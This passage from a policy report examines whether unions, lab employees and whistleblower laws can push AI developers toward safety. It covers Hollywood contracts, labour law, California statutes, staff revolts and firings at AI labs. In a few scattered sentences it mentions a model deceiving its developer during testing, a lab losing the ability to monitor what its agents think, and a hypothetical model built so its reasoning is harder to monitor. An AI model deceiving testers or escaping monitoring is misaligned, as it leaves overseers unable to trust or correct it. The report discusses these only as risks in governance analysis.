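The first three pass all four tests for a binding duty, because a studio owes each one and the WGA can take a breach to an arbitrator who can order a remedy. The contract requires studios to disclose their use of AI only to the writer, and it removes much of the financial reason to replace writers without banning AI scripts outright. The former White House economic adviser Bharat Ramamurti, who presents the strike as a model for giving workers a say over AI, overstates these clauses in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*. He writes that studios must disclose their use of AI to the public and may not use it to generate original content in place of human writers.

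None of the provisions deals with how a developer tests or secures a model. The strike that won them was also costly for the writers. The WGA's health plan lost $122 million over 2023 and 2024, which TheWrap attributes to rising costs and a shortage of work after the strike.

### The contracts of 2026

Those losses dominated the next negotiation. The union mainly wanted to rescue the health plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild members ratify new contract with studios* (2026), and few people wanted another stoppage in a shrinking industry. The two sides reached a deal on 4 April 2026, about three weeks after talks began, according to the Associated Press' *Screenwriters overwhelmingly approve a 4-year contract with Hollywood studios* (2026). The deal puts $321 million into the health plan, $280 million of it from the studios, and 90.4% of the 4,738 members who voted approved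 it.

The four-year contract that Hollywood writers ratified mostly keeps their existing terms on AI. Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026), which relays the American trade press, describes one addition. Studios must inform the WGA and negotiate with it if they use writers' material to train commercial generative AI systems. The studios have not promised to pay for that use, and a duty to negotiate is much weaker than a duty to obtain consent.

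The writers' new contract runs until 1 May 2030, a year longer than usual. It includes the usual no-strike promise, so the writers have agreed not to strike over AI until then. Clauses from 2023 will have to cover whatever AI systems the studios are using in 2030.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also accepted a four-year term in its new contract, which members ratified on 4 June 2026 with 91.42% in favour. The previous contract, from 2023, had required studios to get an actor's consent for a digital replica and to pay the actor for it. The union's magazine article *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) lists further AI protections among the new contract's gains, alongside a plan to merge two pension funds.

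### Why the clauses stop at the employer

A contract binds only the parties to it. If a studio licenses its scripts to OpenAI for training, the studio must tell the WGA, but OpenAI has no obligation to the WGA. Amazon is a partial exception, because it belongs to the studios' alliance and also trains its own models. But the contract governs Amazon as an employer of screenwriters and sets no requirements for how its AI engineers test a model.

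US law limits which demands a union can back with a strike. In *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court divided lawful bargaining subjects into mandatory ones, which are pay, hours and working conditions, and permissive ones, which are all the rest. A union can raise a permissive subject but can't hold up a contract or strike over it.

New technology does not fall clearly on either side of this line. In *Fibreboard* (1964) the Court required a company to bargain before replacing its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees. But Justice Potter Stewart wrote in an influential concurrence that employers should not have to bargain over decisions such as investing in labour-saving machinery. In *First National Maintenance* (1981) the Court let a company close part of its business without bargaining over the decision, as long as it bargained over the effects. Common Dreams' *Bargaining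 to Save Our Jobs from Artificial Intelligence* argues that "effects bargaining" typically means a little severance pay and perhaps some retraining after the jobs have gone.

An employer that wants to use software to discipline its staff probably has to bargain with their union first, because discipline is plainly a condition of employment. An outside developer's testing of a model before sale is almost certainly at most a permissive subject, which the employer can refuse to bargain over. The cases in between are uncertain enough that the Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* calls for Congress to clarify workers' right to bargain over AI.

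The ban on secondary boycotts is a bigger obstacle to reaching developers. Since 1947, unions have not been allowed to strike or picket one company to put pressure on another. If electricians at a construction firm refused to finish a data centre for OpenAI until OpenAI accepted outside safety audits, their dispute would be with OpenAI, but the strike would hit the construction firm, which has no say over audits. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces the NLRA, would have to ask a court to halt the strike if it found reasonable cause to think the ban applied. The companies could also sue the union for damages.

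A public-spirited motive does not make a secondary boycott legal. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. They wanted nothing for themselves, but the Supreme Court ruled in *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* (1982) that their refusal was an illegal secondary boycott. Unions may still hand out leaflets and ask consumers to avoid a product. The farm workers who organised the grape boycott could go further because the National Labor Relations Act, including its ban on secondary boycotts, does not cover farm workers.

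These limits apply to a movement that is already small in the private sector, where 6% of workers were union members in 2024, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank. Bargaining rights also depend on who runs the NLRB. Republicans gained a three-to-one majority there in the summer of 2026, and Pierson-Scheinberg (*Top Five Labor Law Developments For July 2026*, 2026) says this could lead the board to revisit its decisions on bargaining obligations, among other subjects.

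### Works councils in Germany

German workers can block some workplace technology without striking. In any workplace with at least five permanent employees, the staff may elect a works council, which is legally separate from a union. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has interpreted this to include any technology capable of such monitoring, which covers a lot of modern software.

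If a German employer and its works council can't agree, either can call in a conciliation board, with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, whose decision is binding. The employer has to wait for that decision, whereas an American employer can impose its last offer after a deadlock. A labour court can also order the German employer to switch the system off until the board decides. Since 2021 the works council has been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess an AI system.

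The right protects workers from monitoring but does not let a council veto automation that eliminates jobs. The council can demand consultation on major restructuring and compensation for the people affected, but it cannot stop the plan. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to halt one employer's policy on ChatGPT because the employer could not see what employees did with the chatbot, which they used through a web browser with their own accounts.

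Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* uses a case study of Deutsche Telekom to argue that strong worker rights encourage employers to use AI to complement skills instead of replacing them. Commonplace's *Breaking AI's Black Box* proposes a milder system for the United States than Germany's. Companies with 500 or more employees would have to consult workers before deploying AI that affects their pay, hours or conditions, but they would still make the final decision and would have to issue it in writing.

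EU law adds a weaker right across all member states. Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them, as *AI regulation in the EU and the world of work* (Moore, Petrucci and Muldoon, 2025) explains. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, including this one, to December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review. Moore and colleagues argue that the act as a whole puts business interests far ahead of workers'. None of these European rights would let workers tell the developer of a frontier model how to train it, unless they worked for that developer.

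### California's workplace laws

Unions lobby for many statutes, which can also protect people who have no union. In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its notice requirements would burden businesses that used even innocuous tools. The unions then backed a new version, SB 947, and a larger package of bills. In early September 2026 nine union-backed AI bills awaited his decision, according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*.

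Newsom signed SB 947 and four other bills on 30 September, a day after the White House Accord, and had signed several more earlier that month. The table below follows the list published by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored or supported all of the bills.

| Law | Main requirement | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Human oversight and corroborating data before an employer uses AI to discipline or fire someone | Employers |
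| SB 951 | More information for workers about layoffs that AI causes; a state study of AI's effect on hiring | Employers; the state employment department |
| AB 1331 | No AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Employers |
| AB 1883 | No AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect their neural data | Employers |
| AB 1979 | Licensed professionals, not AI, make clinical decisions | Health-care providers |
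| SB 928 | No replacement of faculty by AI | California State University |
| AB 2148 | School employees and contractors must be people | Public schools |
| AB 1609 | A human customer-service representative within 15 minutes of a request | Businesses that serve customers |

Every duty in the table falls on a deployer or a public body. OpenAI and Anthropic have to obey SB 947 when they manage their own Californian staff, just as other employers, such as supermarkets, do. A ninth law, AB 1776, gives the state more tools against monopolies and could conceivably apply to a developer, but as competition law rather than a safety rule.

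The unions won less than they first asked for. For example, the version of AB 1331 that stalled in the state Senate in 2025 also covered break rooms and cafeterias. Still, Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, said the bills had survived a lobbying campaign that cost companies millions of dollars, and SB 947 reversed the veto of a year earlier.

Rules for deployers can also shrink the market for a product. Nicolle Pillion, who answers urgent calls from patients at a large hospital, told CBS News that software repeatedly informed her during calls that she lacked empathy and told her how to change her voice. AB 1883 appears to forbid this kind of monitoring, so makers of such software will lose their Californian customers. The EU's AI Act contains a rare workplace rule that binds makers directly. Its ban on inferring workers' emotions covers selling a system for that purpose as well as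 using one, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes.

### Labour's allies in parliament

If unions can bargain only with employers, they could try to reach developers through the political parties that have traditionally represented workers. Korpi's theory treats such parties as half of labour's strength. The best evidence so far on how parties approach AI and work comes from *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), which analysed 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026.

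A search for terms related to AI and automation left 19,411 speeches. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then picked out the 5,317 that concerned work. It recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done about it. The model was not given the speaker's party. On 538 speeches that a researcher had also coded by hand, its relevance judgments matched the researcher's 97.8% of the time. It did somewhat less well at classifying the arguments.

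| Response that speakers proposed | Share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Enabling and investing in AI | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training workers | 20.6% |
| Compensating those who lose out | 2.3% |

Radical-left parties were the only party family that mainly wanted regulation, and about nine in ten of their speeches with a clear diagnosis treated AI as a threat to work. Greens split evenly between regulating AI and enabling it. Social democrats, the traditional allies of unions in much of Europe, mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often but leaned towards enabling AI. Radical-right parties spoke about AI like conservatives, even though earlier research links exposure to automation with votes for the radical right. Parties in government favoured adoption more than opposition parties did.

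This is discouraging for unions, because the parties most likely to restrict AI seldom lead governments. But the study measures what politicians say in national chambers, not how they vote, and it leaves out state legislatures such as California's. Speeches on AI and work were well below 1% of the total even in 2026, so many parties may not have settled their positions. The study also counts worker consultation, limits on surveillance and taxes on robots as "regulation", and a politician could support all of those without proposing a duty on developers.

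### Electricians, teachers and data centres

Unions also disagree with one another about how much AI to allow. The building trades profit from its growth. Hsu, in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, reported for NPR that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) had asked its 900,000 members to urge their elected officials to oppose any moratorium on data centres. Don Slaiman, a political coordinator at the union, rejected the common claim that the work is temporary, saying that the IBEW had contracts extending years ahead and that its members would be upgrading the equipment long after construction ended.

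This puts the electricians at odds with some of labour's closest allies in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on new AI data centres. Local campaigns against data centres involve voters more than unions. Most other unions want limits on how employers use AI and have no particular stake in construction. The AFL-CIO includes both groups, and its message reflects that. Shuler says the federation is not against technology but wants workers to have input and control. In the federation's survey of 1,200 workers, 95% wanted people rather than AI to decide on hiring, firing and pay.

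The split matters because the electricians can disrupt AI developers far more than writers or teachers can, since developers need working data centres to run their models. The law forbids the electricians to use that power for a safety campaign against a developer, as in the example above, and their union currently has strong reasons not to want to.

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has gone furthest beyond the classroom and its own contracts. In September 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, said that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction" and called on policymakers to act, according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*. A large union with money, lobbyists and members across the country could do a lot for a safety bill, much as the AFL-CIO did for the job safety law of 1970. But the AFT also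 has ties to the developers. In 2025 it announced a $23 million training academy for teachers with funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. This gives the union something to lose in a fight with them, though it doesn't make Weingarten's call insincere.

### When members' interests match the public's

A common objection to relying on unions is that they exist to serve their members. The IBEW's position on data centres and some of California's new laws support this objection. A rule that school employees must be people, for example, protects teachers' jobs whether or not a particular AI tutor would help pupils.

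Nurses are the best counterexample. Some hospitals have introduced software to calculate how many hours of nursing a patient needs, which affects staffing, and to automate the handover between shifts. National Nurses United objected that these systems missed things an experienced nurse would see and so endangered patients. According to Hsu, the union has got some hospitals to negotiate over the systems but has not been able to stop their use altogether. Its affiliate, the California Nurses Association, sponsored AB 1979, which extends a similar protection to patients whose nurses have no union.

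Nurses have made this sort of argument before, and some evidence supports them. The same Californian union campaigned for a 1999 law that limits how many patients a hospital can assign to each nurse. The limits made nurses' jobs easier and may also have saved lives. *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken et al., 2010) estimated that New Jersey hospitals would have had 13.9% fewer surgical deaths if they had matched California's staffing. The study compared hospitals at one point in time, so other differences between the states could explain part of the gap.

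Strikes, the nurses' main source of leverage, can also harm the public. In *Do Strikes Kill?* (2012), the economists Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner found that in-hospital deaths rose by 18.3% among patients admitted during nurses' strikes in New York State from 1984 to 2004. Nurses' judgement also will not always be better than the software's. If a tool became clearly better than nurses at spotting an infection, a clause that let nurses ignore it would protect their authority but put patients at risk.

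Interests seem to coincide when workers have to deal with a system's mistakes and can see them happen. A nurse notices when software discharges a patient too early. But the people who can see a model deceive its developer during testing work inside the laboratories, so a nurse's experience is much less useful for the risks that SB 53 addresses.

Calling job protection "safety" doesn't give a union any new way to make a developer test its models, though some researchers would reject the distinction between workers' interests and safety. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the loss of human agency and economic dignity at work. It also cites the worry that replacing human labour weakens people's influence over society, which would eventually weaken strikes too. This is a reasonable case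 for taking job loss seriously.

### Proposals for sectoral bargaining

Several labour think tanks want to move bargaining from the single workplace to the whole industry, which US law currently makes difficult. According to the Economic Policy Institute, unions can propose that an industry's employers bargain together but can't insist on it. Hollywood's studios bargain together voluntarily. States can't easily create their own system either, because the NLRA displaces most state law on private-sector bargaining.

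The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, a November 2026 brief by Patrick Oakford, recommends that Congress lift this pre-emption for bargaining with multiple employers over AI and related technologies. It also examines industry standards boards, on which workers, employers and officials set minimum conditions together. States can already create these boards, and OnLabor's *Building Worker Power in a Precarious Federal Landscape* gives California's Fast Food Council as an example.

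Later that month, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* put more weight on ordinary unions and on the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, a bill to make organising easier. In an earlier paper on AI, the institute also suggested sectoral bargaining or boards of the kind Roosevelt describes.

Sectoral bargaining would fix some of the weaknesses described above. Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2026) has drafted a model law that makes technology use and job displacement compulsory subjects of bargaining, which would remove the doubt that the Supreme Court's cases created. The law's minimum standards would bind every employer in the sector, with or without a union. The Center for American Progress's *New Modeling Shows Sectoral Bargaining Could Dramatically Expand Union Coverage* estimates that the share of American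 workers with a union contract could more than double. Only about one worker in nine has that coverage now, so a doubling would still leave most workers without it.

A sectoral agreement might put some indirect pressure on developers. If it required every hospital to buy only systems that nurses could override, a developer could not avoid the terms by selling to a different hospital, and would have to build that feature or give up the market. Purchasing terms would then influence developers much more than they do today, though they still wouldn't cover a developer's in-house experiments.

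Practical objections also come from the labour side. The Nation's *How Workers Can Achieve Real Power* raises doubts about how a government-run system would fare under a hostile administration and whether minimum standards would become maximums. The first worry looks well founded in 2026, given the changes at the NLRB. The Roosevelt proposal and the PRO Act also depend on Congress. The House passed the PRO Act in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never voted on it.

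The versions of the PRO Act that the House passed would have legalised secondary strikes. This provision has little to do with AI, but it is the part of the act that matters most for binding developers. It would have let electricians lawfully refuse to work on a data centre until its owner accepted safety audits, if their union ever decided that the audits were worth more to its members than the construction work.

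## Employees of AI laboratories

Laboratory staff can put pressure on a developer directly, without a secondary strike, because the developer employs them. Engineers could refuse to train a model until an outside body had tested it. Since 2018 laboratory staff have tried petitions, a mass threat to resign and a union drive. Some of these got results within days, but the results have seldom been binding.

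### Scarce skill and inside knowledge

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's London laboratory DeepMind, remarked that there "aren't enough researchers to go around" and that individual researchers therefore have a lot of power. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, takes this remark as a starting point. Bargaining power, in this analysis, is the ability to make the other side pay for failing to agree while keeping one's own costs low. Belfield assessed it with five factors from labour economics:

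- **Product.** Online services need constant maintenance, so a company can't stockpile output before a strike. Companies that sell to the public also have more to fear from bad publicity.
- **Production.** The work depends on highly skilled people who are hard to replace.
- **Labour market.** Demand for AI specialists exceeded supply, and people with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.
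- **Commitment.** In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, against 5% of all technology workers.
- **Structure of bargaining.** This favoured employers, because few staff had a union and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

Belfield left two questions open: whether the supply of talent would catch up with demand, and whether a larger workforce would stay united.

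AI talent has remained scarce so far, at least at the top. According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), DeepMind is so worried about losing people that it has had no layoffs in years. Unity among employees has been harder to sustain.

Staff also know things that outsiders don't, such as whether the company ran a safety test properly. A single employee can report this without persuading colleagues to strike, but the report achieves little unless it reaches someone with the power to act on it.

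### Project Maven

Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against the company's part in it. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, including a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

Later events don't support Belfield's suggestion that employees had become a "veto player" in military AI, meaning that the government and Google's managers could not change course without their agreement. Google removed the promise from its website in February 2025, as Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* recounts. In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and went ahead with the deal despite a letter against it signed by more than 600 employees.

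Part of the explanation may be that engineers who left Google in protest had fewer places to go, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed comparable contracts. Anthropic refused. Google had also become more willing to punish dissent. In 2024 it fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026).

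Google could delete its 2018 promise, just as Anthropic could delete its pledge to pause. Two Google employees saw this problem within months. Belfield quotes their email about another project, in which they wrote that staff organising against each new project "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions".

### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid". The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company and had a stated duty to humanity rather than to investors. *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) reported that hundreds of employees backed Altman over the weekend. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors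 resigned and Altman returned. Within five days of the dismissal OpenAI agreed to bring him back, and most of the directors left.

The staff showed more disruptive power than any other group in the AI industry has, and they did it without a union. They barely faced Olson's collective-action problem, because Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so signing carried little risk, and each new signature made it safer for the next person. They also had a financial reason to save the company. TBPN Digest (2025), summarising a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Nearly 800 employees stood to profit from it.

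The letter imposed no safety duty on OpenAI, and its main demand was the removal of the people with the clearest legal duty to put safety before profit. This seriously weakens the hope that more power for staff will mean more safety. Signing the letter doesn't prove that employees cared little about safety, because the board had told them almost nothing. According to TBPN Digest, directors had found that Altman misrepresented the safety approvals for enhancements to GPT-4. If the board had published that evidence, fewer people might have signed.

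A threat to resign also suited the employees' demand, because such threats work well for something a company can do at once and in full view, such as reinstating an executive. They work less well for a duty to test every future model, because staff would have to check that the company was complying and renew the threat whenever it stopped. For that, staff would need a lasting organisation or an outside enforcer, and in November 2023 they created neither.

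The employees most worried about safety had much less leverage. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". A company can release its next product more easily without such employees than without the engineers who build it. When they leave, the company also has fewer internal critics.

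### The right to warn

A day or so after Leike's criticism, Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, had expected to give up most of his family's wealth. Within about a week, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares, would drop the terms from its exit papers and would release most former staff from their promises.

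The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* followed in June 2024, so it can't have caused that retreat. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, six of them anonymously. They asked AI companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts
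- a culture that tolerates open criticism
- no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed

No law obliged the companies to agree. The releases that OpenAI sent to former staff probably bind the company, since a former employee could show the release to a judge if OpenAI sued them for criticising it. But the releases only removed a restriction on speech and placed no requirements on OpenAI's models.

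The letter's legal argument had a more lasting influence than its requests to companies. The signatories observed that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. California and members of Congress later took up this point.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff are trying to build a lasting organisation, which OpenAI's staff never had. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) there voted by 98% to seek recognition for the CWU and another union, Unite. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, they want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, restore the 2018 promise, set up an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Some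 have discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop improving products such as Gemini.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through the state mediation service. The talks failed to satisfy the unions, and on 12 November they applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). On 1 December Steinhorn expected a vote "soon" among about 1,200 staff, in which a simple majority of those voting would be enough. (Earlier reports put the number at about 1,000.)

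If the union won the vote, Google would have to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, which are the subjects compulsory bargaining covers in Britain. The union could also raise the demands that started the campaign, but Google could decline to discuss them. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported in May that business strategy and corporate governance were understood to be out of scope, and Google now makes the same argument.

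British law also presumes that a collective agreement is not enforceable in court unless it says otherwise in writing, although terms that pass into individual employment contracts are enforceable. A right to refuse military projects could become binding through those contracts, but an ethics body with power over the company would need something stronger. A strike for the right to refuse would probably also have a safer legal basis than one to cancel a Pentagon contract, because the right seems more like a condition of employment.

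Other unions may follow. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google would let the Prospect union recruit on its premises after a new law gave unions a right of access to workplaces.

### Pacing the Frontier and the Brockman donation

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that called for a collective slowdown in AI development. In March, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent*. Such letters counter the standard excuse that a company that slows down alone will just fall behind.

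In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for a slower pace, and Hassabis supported him. OpenAI promised to let outside safety assessors work inside the company, but on 9 October it was still finalising the contracts, according to its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The letter may have helped prompt these responses, although the hacking incidents would have put pressure on the companies without it. The signatories did not obtain a date, an enforcer or a penalty.

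Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes a way to strengthen such a letter. Suppose OpenAI wanted to build a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic would otherwise do it first. Organised staff at each company could threaten to strike if their own employer went ahead, so neither company could use the other as an excuse. The essay concedes that this might be on the edge of what the law allows, and it would not stop Meta or a Chinese developer.

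OpenAI's staff had a clearer success that autumn, over a political donation. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, and had already paid half. After the group helped to defeat the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act in a congressional primary, Brockman met "massive pushback" from employees, according to NDTV Profit. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), relaying Semafor's report on leaked internal messages, says that staff warned of damage to OpenAI's reputation and of colleagues leaving for Anthropic. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman then told staff he had no plans to pay the second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction".

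The accounts don't give the number of employees who complained, and the public was angry too, so staff may deserve only part of the credit. "No plans" is also not a promise, so Brockman remains free to donate next year. But the threat staff raised was realistic, because a rival with a stronger reputation for safety was hiring. Competition makes developers reluctant to slow down, but it also gives their employees other places to work.

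### Shares, secrecy and dismissal

Most private employees in the United States work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI blamed how he communicated with METR and put nothing in writing.

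The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of passing details of model designs to an outside researcher, and that it asked them to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the firings. The three deny breaking any rules. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even a justified dismissal of this kind will make colleagues warier of talking to independent evaluators.

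Federal labour law bars an employer from firing two or more employees for joint action over their working conditions, even if they have no union. The Astral Codex Ten essay suggests that this could cover demands about whistleblower protection, the staffing of safety teams and the automation of researchers' own jobs. It probably would not cover a strike over a model's danger to the public. The law also excludes supervisors, who may include many senior researchers who lead teams. The essay relies mainly on the scarcity of top researchers rather than on legal protection, arguing that a company would not dare to fire dozens of them at once. The October dismissals are consistent with this, since losing three people harms a company much less than losing dozens.

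Shares that employees have not yet earned, or can't yet sell, give them a reason to stay and to want a high valuation, but an employee who has already sold shares for millions can afford to resign. The share sale planned in November 2023 gave OpenAI's staff an incentive to stay and keep the valuation high while a safety-minded board was asking for their trust.

Confidentiality terms restrain even former employees. Some DeepMind contracts in Britain forbid employees from criticising the company for life. The clause became public in October 2026, when the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over military work. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Google said it would not enforce the clause against former employees and removed the lifelong part for new hires, but it left existing contracts unchanged. Steinhorn reports that by December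 Google was considering changing those too. British law voids any contract term that would block a protected whistleblowing report. One employee told the Washington Post that the clause might therefore be unenforceable and serve only to intimidate people.

### Are staff less worried than their managers?

Giving employees more power would make AI safer only if they wanted more safety than their managers do. In an online discussion, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, one participant who had talked to employees at major laboratories thought they were generally less concerned about safety than management, but admitted to having little data. Another made the common objection that unions serve their members, and expected AI employees to want aggressive commercialisation.

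A third participant argued the opposite, that workers have more reason than managers to be cautious. A company keeps much of the profit from a powerful model while everyone shares the danger, so managers will take too many risks. Workers share the danger but get less of the profit, and they may lose their jobs if progress is fast. The argument is sound for contractors who label data, but the participant limited it to workers without stock options, which excludes most of the people with real leverage at OpenAI or Anthropic.

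Events since then support both sides. The revolt of 2023 supports the pessimists, but only weakly, because the staff knew so little. The quarrel over Brockman's donation is better evidence for the optimists, because employees objected to their own president's support for a campaign against regulation. The 1,200 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" show that many staff are worried, but Google and Meta alone employ well over 200,000 people, most of whom don't work on AI, so the letter can't show what a typical researcher thinks. Some managers have also called for a slowdown, which is easier for them than acting on it.

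Employees also disagree about which dangers matter. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that Liguori thinks attention to "rogue" models lets leaders avoid blame for decisions they are making now. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American colleagues seemed more concerned about AI's threat to human existence than about military contracts. Belfield was right to treat cohesion as an open question, since a union representing all of these people might well agree on nothing stricter than the right to refuse a project.

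### How whistleblower protection works

Whistleblower protection lets a single employee help enforce a safety obligation without majority support from coworkers. For example, a developer's published framework may promise a particular test before each release, and an engineer may learn that the company skipped it. The public can't see this, and neither can the attorney general, who has no inspectors at the company. If the engineer reports it, the attorney general knows which records to demand and can sue for a breach of SB 53.

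The law has to protect employees well enough that some will risk reporting. SB 53 lets some safety staff sue over retaliation and forbids developers to block protected reports by contract. An employee who sues must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. Shifting the burden of proof helps employees because employers rarely write down that they fired someone for whistleblowing.

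In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would be broader than California's law in most respects.

| | California SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI; a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology |
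| Who may receive the report | The attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, or a superior |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, with injunctions and legal fees | A complaint to the Labor Department, then a federal lawsuit if it is slow; reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| Anonymous internal channel | Compulsory for large developers | Not required |

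California's general labour code protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities, which partly makes up for the state's narrow definition of a protected employee. An engineer outside the safety team could report the skipped test under that code, but would have no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The right-to-warn signatories identified this gap. New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that cover substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety in any industry.

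Neither California's SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect an employee for talking to a journalist or an independent evaluator, so the three researchers whom OpenAI fired could not rely on SB 53 for their contacts with METR or other outside experts. Korbak might have a better argument based on his internal warnings. He says he told the company for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. He would have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and that his warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him anyway.

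## Independent researchers and civil society organisations

The whistleblower rights in SB 53 exist partly because organisations outside the laboratories campaigned for them. These groups, and the independent researchers who work with them, cannot withhold labour from a developer, so it can ignore them without losing production. They can supply evidence, draft laws, build coalitions to support those drafts, and go to court or persuade public officials to do so. All of these methods depend on the power of others, usually legislatures, governors or judges.

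### SB 1047

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author, and its "sponsors" are outside groups that propose it, often help write it and then lobby for it. Senator Scott Wiener authored SB 1047. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which mostly works on economic policy.

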